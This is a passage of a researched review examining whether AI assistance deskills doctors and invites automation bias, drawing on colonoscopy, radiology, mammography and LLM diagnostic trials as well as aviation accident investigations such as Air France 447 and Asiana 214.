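When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). This was higher than their unassisted rate in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. The drop from 28.4% could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02), but the rate with AI was still well below what would be expected from trials of the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not, an increase of about a fifth. If AI had increased detection by the same proportion in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI would have been about 34%.

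One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the doctors were as skilled as before and AI raised their detection rate by a fifth, a rate of 25.3% with AI would imply about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% that the researchers observed. The figures are therefore consistent with no deskilling. They are also consistent with doctors inspecting the colon less carefully whether or not they were using AI, and the software making up for only part of the loss.

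The patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on the waiting list for diagnostic examinations, who may have been less urgent cases. The patients' recorded characteristics explain little of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate by roughly one point, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. However, the records give no reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so they could be missing important differences.

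Osmani also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which might have left doctors rushed or tired. But the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, some of which replaced screening. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the colon while withdrawing the scope, which would have helped to show whether doctors were hurrying.

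In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation". They suggested that when software reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. This could make them better overall as long as the AI is on. But the study didn't measure where doctors directed their attention, so it can't show that this happened. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but weren't included in the Polish study's detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that any loss might indeed be larger for these lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort, and described their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

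### No decline at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, as in Poland. From nearly 19,000 patients, the researchers selected 4,712 by propensity-score matching, which pairs patients whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to have an AI-assisted examination. Half of those selected had been examined with AI and half without.

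To look for changes over time, they used cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running score. Suppose the benchmark is a detection rate of 25%. In a simple version, the score rises by 0.75 each time a doctor finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 each time she doesn't. If she performs at the benchmark, the gains and losses cancel out and a graph of her score stays roughly level. The line starts to climb if she improves and to fall if she gets worse. The graph can reveal a gradual change that a single before-and-after comparison would miss.

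The researchers called doctors "high detectors" if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced, and "low detectors" if they had found them in fewer. Both groups improved when they used AI. In examinations without it, the high detectors' curves rose faster over time and the low detectors' curves showed no significant change. Regression to the mean should have pulled the high detectors' rates down, which makes their result somewhat more reassuring.

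An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), overstated the case when it called this "the first robust evidence" that long-term use of such software doesn't deskill doctors. Every doctor in the study had access to AI, so nobody knows how they would have developed without it. Three years is long enough to get better at colonoscopy through ordinary practice, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. The editorial acknowledges that the study covered only one centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the software among its authors. It also wrongly reports that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the Polish doctors were experienced.

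Henry and East also noted that, in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI had found more of the larger adenomas than doctors using it, and had detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. They suggested that the software might distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. If so, AI could raise a doctor's adenoma detection rate without making her patients safer.

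In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They also argued that the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, were too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed in ways that the matching missed. This explanation is plausible. Some of the reply's percentages are hard to reconcile with its counts, however. It reports high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to cancer, in 4.6% of the group without AI and 3.0% of the group with it, but the counts are 79 and 72, which would be nearly equal rates in two groups of 2,356 patients.

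The group's defence also weakens its main result a little. If the matching missed differences between patients examined with and without AI, it might also have missed changes over the three years in the patients examined without AI. If more of the later patients had adenomas, that could have hidden a decline in doctors' skill. Nothing in the published exchange suggests that this happened, but the Polish and Japanese studies both have the basic weakness of comparing different patients at different times.

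### Testing doctors after removing AI

In both countries, doctors were still using AI on some patients when researchers measured their performance without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors after the software had been removed completely. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the lining, so a laboratory doesn't need to confirm that it is an adenoma.

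| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but this gain almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and the last phase came about a year and a half after the first, so ordinary improvement might have hidden a loss of skill.

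For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The true change could plausibly range from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of two or three. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. But AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. If those doctors paid little attention to the software, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

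Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right if the harm is temporary. A doctor who uses AI every other day may search less carefully on the days without it, then return to her old habits once it is permanently removed. The last Norwegian phase lasted for months, so a brief dip at the start would have had little effect on the average.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* found that radiologists temporarily reported lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers, in fewer scans after they stopped using AI. Three senior radiologists had reported on 980 chest scans before they used AI. After about 26 months of routine use, they stopped using it and reread the same scans, first just after stopping and again after three months without AI. They reported at least one nodule in 37.8% of scans originally, 26.5% just after stopping and 43.2%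 three months later.

Because the radiologists read the same scans each time, a change in patients can't explain the result. But nobody established which nodules were real, so the study measures how often the radiologists reported nodules, not how often they were right. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less, which the radiologists may have missed after two years with AI or decided weren't worth mentioning. The first reports also came from ordinary clinical work, whereas the rereadings were for research and used the images alone. That difference might explain some of the initial drop but not the later rise, since both rereadings followed the same rules. Having seen the scans three months earlier could have contributed to the rise. The study is a good reason to look for a temporary loss elsewhere, but with only three radiologists, it can't show how common such a loss is.

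There is even less evidence for other specialties. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of AI and diagnosis in any specialty, including studies of unassisted performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine studies the review mainly relies on, only the Polish one measured unassisted performance after exposure, and none measured it in pathologists.

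### What happens when hospitals get AI

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report a much larger study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. The VA chose facilities at random to receive detection software. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that got the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't. Doctors benefited about equally whether their earlier rates were high or low.

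The study tested the effect of having AI available, so it provides almost no evidence about doctors' skill without it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of which examinations used the software. About three-quarters of the doctors they surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If doctors worked without AI in a fifth of examinations and their detection rate in those fell by six percentage points, as in Poland, the overall rate would drop by only 1.2 points, which the gain from AI would easily hide.

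Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group often use AI on other patients and so may do worse than usual without it. The VA's comparison facilities had not received the software, and the facilities that had it still did better by about five points, so deskilling in the comparison group can't account for the whole benefit. It might account for some of it, since the gain in the pooled trials was eight points. But the VA's gain may also have been smaller because its doctors started from a higher rate and didn't always use the software.

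Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA had used these results in deciding to buy the software for all its facilities. He regards deskilling as an open question and compares the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which might make drivers more accident-prone when they drive without them. Once every facility has the software, the VA will no longer have a comparison group of doctors who work without it.

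### Detection is only part of understanding

None of these studies tested whether doctors could predict what the software would miss, or what they knew about the disease, such as which growths are dangerous, how they develop and when the patient should come back. Spotting an adenoma is a visual skill, and a doctor who understands the disease can still miss a flat growth because she withdrew the camera too quickly.

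A lower detection rate could reflect a lapse of attention, less effort or less skill at spotting growths. Several commentators cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people moved their eyes less when watching colonoscopy videos that AI was marking. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching systematically. That would be a problem of attention. Doctors might carry the habit over to examinations without AI, but the experiment only recorded people while AI was helping them, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

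If doctors have stopped searching carefully, hospitals might restore their performance within days with a reminder or a minimum inspection time. If doctors can no longer recognise certain growths, they will need practice with feedback. The three radiologists' recovery fits a change of habit somewhat better, though three months of reading scans without AI also gave them practice.

### A trial that would settle it

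Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order. This design removes much of the noise from differences between doctors, but any lasting effect of AI would carry over into a later period without it. To measure lasting effects, researchers also need doctors who haven't yet used AI.

A better trial would combine the VA's random choice of hospitals with the Polish centres' AI-off days. Researchers would first measure every doctor's unassisted detection rate for several months, then give AI to a random half of the hospitals. Doctors there would use it on most days but work without it on randomly chosen days. Researchers would compare unassisted detection rates on those days with rates at the hospitals without AI over the same months, so that a national event like Poland's suspension of screening would affect both groups.

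The trial would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28.4% and 22.4%. In practice it would need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many. The VA alone performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so a trial of this size is feasible.

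Doctors in both groups should also search the same recorded examinations for growths that experts have already confirmed, so that differences between patients can't affect the comparison. Eye tracking and withdrawal times would help to show whether doctors miss growths because they search poorly or because they don't recognise what is on the screen. After a year or two, the researchers would remove the AI and keep testing for several months to see whether any loss persists. To test understanding as well, they would ask doctors to explain why a marked area is or isn't suspicious, predict which growths the software will miss, and decide how to follow up patients whose cases they haven't seen before.

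## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Testing doctors without AI shows what they can do alone, but most will work with it switched on and may not notice when it makes a mistake. To test for this, researchers choose cases with known answers, give doctors wrong AI advice on some of them, and count how often the doctors still get the answer right. Similar experiments on automation plant a fault in a system to see whether the person overseeing it notices.

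The count means little without a comparison. Doctors nearly always do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, if only because right advice helps. To find out whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, researchers also need to know how doctors judge the same cases alone.

### What AI adds to breast screening

The harm from wrong advice has to be weighed against the benefit of right advice. The best measure of that benefit comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

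Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI (338 among 53,043) and 5.0 per 1,000 without it (262 among 52,872). AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15, without a significant rise in false alarms.

Screening also misses some cancers, which doctors diagnose before the woman's next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these "interval cancers" and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, which was enough to rule out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Lund University's *AI support in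 breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers as 82 and 93, from which one can work out the sensitivity of screening, the share of cancers it catches:

sensitivity with AI = 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

sensitivity without AI = 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have harmed anyone. But its results include the cancers that the software missed and any mistakes radiologists made by trusting it too much. Over-reliance may have led radiologists to miss some cancers, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

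### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

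| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

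Part of the inexperienced group's 60-percentage-point gap must come from correct suggestions raising one score, rather than wrong suggestions lowering the other. The size of that part is unknown because nobody judged the mammograms without advice. The mammograms shown with wrong suggestions were also different from those shown with correct ones, and may have been harder to judge. Choosing the wrong category doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

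Expertise gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers' clean results fell from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers had 19 both times. With so few readers, the lack of any drop among the most experienced may be luck, but both studies suggest that people who know more are harder to mislead.

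### Cancers that the AI doesn't mark

An overseer can question an AI's wrong suggestion, but when the AI misses something, there is no suggestion to question. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same mammograms six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the software missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

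On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

False alarms did not cause the same harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged when they used it, compared with 21% when they worked without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with AI, although the software had marked three spots, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers.

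Both results could also have occurred because the readers had become less willing to call women back by the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the AI showed them. The experiment can't fully rule this out because all the readers worked without AI first, when a random half should have started with it.

When readers missed a cancer, eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In comments quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib's team attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But readers typically spent 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks, so the difference amounts to less than one fixation per mammogram. That seems too little to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. Some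 readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

Directing radiologists' attention is useful when the software is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of 12 other screening radiologists. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that AI improved their accuracy by helping them concentrate on suspicious areas.

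### Physicians trained to question AI

If doctors follow wrong advice because they don't realise how often language models make mistakes, training ought to help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025 who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

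The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with altered advice. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

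So the course didn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Whether it helped at all is unknown because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered to these physicians, but it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. Physicians given error-free advice had good recommendations for three more cases than the others did, and that help must account for some of the gap between the groups.

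### Good advice that doctors don't use

Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Experts who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

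The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

A physician who copied those answers would have done better than most of her colleagues, but she might never have seen them. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while 29 of the 50 physicians had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month. The trial therefore shows that access to a good model isn't enough, but not whether the physicians rejected good advice or failed to get it.

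A newer trial avoids this problem by showing the same prepared suggestions to every doctor who gets AI help. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. One group answered without AI. The other answered, saw suggestions from GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. Doctors corrected their first answer in 85 (48%) of the 178 instances where it was wrong and GPT-5 was right. They had seen the right answer in all 178, so the uncorrected answers are direct evidence of under-use.

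The same trial found little sign of harm, as only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Judging by the paper's percentages, those 69 were all the answers that started out right, including ones where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk when the advice is wrong must be higher than one in 69. The trial had too few cases of wrong advice to estimate how much higher.

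Before seeing any advice, the AI group had the right diagnosis among their top three in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Chance could explain some of that difference. People may also put less effort into their first attempt when they know help is coming, which would be a drawback of AI even when its advice is good.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem that Goh's trial had exposed by building a version of GPT-4 designed to work through a diagnosis with the doctor. They tested two ways of using it, and both helped. The last column below shows how much of the distance between the unaided doctors and the AI alone the doctors made up when they had AI:

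share of gap closed = (doctors with AI − doctors without AI) ÷ (AI alone − doctors without AI)

| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

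AI helped doctors much more in the two later trials. A better model is not the only reason, since Everett's team also used GPT-4. How doctors receive the advice seems to matter a lot. Bentegeac's comparison group had no reference sources, which made it easier for the AI group to do better.

Other studies also found that doctors did better with AI advice. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient-management questions by 6.5 points, although they took about two minutes longer per case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The study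 had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

These gains also matter for interpreting the Pakistani trial. Bentegeac and colleagues summarise a separate trial by Qazi's group, in which physicians who had taken an AI-literacy course scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it. The two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, but physicians whose advice is wrong half the time might still do better than physicians with no advice.

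### Deferring is different from not understanding

A doctor may accept wrong advice because she doesn't know enough to see that it is wrong, because she knows enough but doesn't look closely, or because she looks and has doubts but decides that the AI is more likely to be right than she is. Deferring despite doubts can be sensible, because anyone who always deferred to GPT-4's own answers on Goh's cases would have scored 92%.

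Taib's experiment comes closest to separating these possibilities, because the same readers had found many of the same cancers six weeks earlier. Unless they had simply become more reluctant to call women back, they had the knowledge and didn't apply it. The result is evidence of a problem with attention or judgement, and doesn't suggest that the readers understood mammograms any less than before.

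*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measures trainee radiologists' knowledge and actions separately in each case. The trainees saw breast images with wrong AI risk estimates, named the BI-RADS category, and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where they named the right category, they changed their recommendation to fit the AI's wrong estimate. They named the wrong category but made the right recommendation in 4.3% of evaluations. The trainees who named the right category could read the image, but in those 19.4% of cases they followed the AI's estimate when choosing what to do. Some may also have been unsure which action each category calls for, which would be a gap in knowledge.

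Doctors who agree with a wrong AI may have reached the same diagnosis on their own, since people and machines find some of the same cases hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this overlap by also running an AI assistant in consultations where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Without the hidden suggestions, a researcher might have blamed the AI for all of the shared mistakes. The assistant improved accuracy overall, but the authors' affiliations include the company that makes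 it.

Physicians also defer to advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

More experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better in both the mammogram and the aneurysm studies, which is the best evidence that knowledge matters too. These readers may also have been more confident, but recognising an error requires knowing what the right answer looks like. If AI keeps trainees from developing that knowledge, as the programming experiments suggest it can, future doctors may be easier to mislead than today's specialists. The experiments with doctors don't test this. They measure whether doctors use what they already know, and a session of an hour or so is too short for anyone's understanding of medicine to change much.

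Bentegeac's doctors probably also lacked some knowledge. A specialist who reads a correct diagnosis and still rejects it may not know the disease well enough to recognise that it fits. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

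### What artificial error rates can't show

AI errors are rare in practice, which makes them hard to study. In the AI half of the MASAI trial, doctors eventually diagnosed about 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women. If the software missed one cancer in ten, a figure assumed here for illustration, a radiologist would have to read nearly 18,000 mammograms to encounter 14 that it missed, whereas Taib's readers encountered 14 in 60 mammograms.

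Including so many errors in a test exaggerates their overall effect. The software in Taib's test missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. A fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity on those cases would lower sensitivity across all cancers by about 11 points. If the software missed only 10% of cancers, the same fall would lower overall sensitivity by about 3 points, which extra detections among the other 90% could easily outweigh.

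It is harder to predict how often each error would mislead doctors in a clinic. Taib's software was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms, which may have made readers more wary, as repeated failures do in a simulator. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after a software update. But doctors in a clinic are responsible for real patients, so they may take more care.

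Two-thirds of Taib's mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a higher share of cancers may unconsciously change how readily radiologists call something abnormal.

High error rates also occur outside experiments. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had already installed. The system missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and about 88% of its alarms were false. Clinicians see one alert at a time, which makes it hard for them to notice such a high failure rate.

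A large screening trial could measure the effect with real errors at their natural rate. Researchers would run the software on the comparison group's stored mammograms, as Cusacovich's team did with its hidden suggestions, to find the cancers it would have missed. They would compare how often radiologists in each group caught the cancers that the software missed or would have missed. If the software missed one cancer in ten, a trial the size of MASAI would provide about 40 such cancers per group, enough to detect a fall as large as the one Taib found but probably not one half that size. Both groups would also need the same number of radiologists per mammogram, unlike in MASAI, where the software's risk score helped decide whether a second radiologist read the mammogram.

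## Accident investigations and practitioners' own accounts

Accident investigators work backwards from real failures, whereas researchers running an experiment choose what will go wrong. Investigators often have second-by-second recordings of what the crew did and said. Programmers' accounts of their own work with AI also describe real events, but usually without recordings. Both can show that people stopped understanding a system, and how it happened. But accident reports leave out the flights that land safely, so they can't show how often such failures occur, or whether automation has caused more harm than it has prevented.

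Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that the crew in a 2013 crash had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", but also that automation had made aviation safer (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

A crew may fail to understand an aircraft because a skill has faded, because they never learned how one of its modes works, or because the manufacturer never told them about it. Only a faded skill counts as deskilling, and investigators rarely have the record of the crew's earlier skill that they would need to prove it.

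### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

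The copilot at the controls raised the aircraft's nose, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and began to stall within about a minute. Ice had made the speed readings wrong for only about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea about three minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

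The copilots said that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they never turned to the procedure for it. The BEA thinks the copilot at the controls may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The approaching stall made the aircraft shake, and his training had linked shaking to excessive speed as well as to stalls, although on the A330 only a stall causes it. At times the flight director also displayed commands to raise the nose. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft couldn't stall, although it could once it was in the backup mode. The stall warning was confusing too, because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Below that speed, the computers rejected the sensor readings that the warning depended on.

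The evidence suggests that the crew had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, rather than that they had lost the skill. Neither copilot had practiced manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed in flight at that height. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, so the problem wasn't unique to these two men.

Pilots' ability to recognise a stall could more plausibly have faded. They learn it in their first hours of basic training and then hardly ever encounter a stall again, and the BEA criticised the industry's assumption that the ability would last. It also quoted an internal Air France review, prompted by other events, that found a "notable loss of good sense and general aeronautical knowledge". This finding is the closest thing in the investigation to evidence of deskilling, but it concerns the airline's pilots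 in general, and the BEA gave no before-and-after measurements to support it.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports. According to Airways, the court said the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. The BEA investigates to prevent further accidents and doesn't assign blame, so the verdict is compatible with its account of what the crew misunderstood. But the verdict makes it harder to attribute the crash solely to autopilot's effect on the pilots' abilities.

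### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high, in good visibility. The pilot flying, a trainee captain, wanted to descend faster and selected an automatic mode. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

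At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly with its engines at idle. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" led him to turn off automatic speed control without meaning to. Sarter and Woods had found similar misunderstandings of the autothrottle in a simulator study twenty years earlier.

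The pilot had probably never learned the autothrottle's logic properly. The NTSB criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing these systems inadequately, and AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that some of the airline's instructors didn't understand the autothrottle very well themselves. The system also had rules few people would guess. If both pilots' flight directors had been off together, the autothrottle would have changed modes again and held 137 knots. The crew switched both off during the approach, but not at the same time.

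The investigators did find some support for Bainbridge's argument about practice. Asiana told its pilots to make full use of automation and didn't encourage them to fly by hand on passenger flights. The NTSB judged that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more during training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This judgement is reasonable, but nobody can test it on a single flight, and it concerns missed practice rather than the loss of a skill. The NTSB also listed fatigue and poor supervision among the contributing factors.

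### The 737 MAX crashes

MCAS, the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain why pilots would have found MCAS unpredictable. Other automatic systems can also move the stabiliser. If one of them wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore stopped the other systems but not MCAS, and a pilot might not know which system was moving the stabiliser.

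On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor on the captain's side was wrong from take-off. His control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, they armed MCAS, a system they had never heard of. The captain undid its movements with a thumb switch through 21 activations, but never said what he was doing. He then asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

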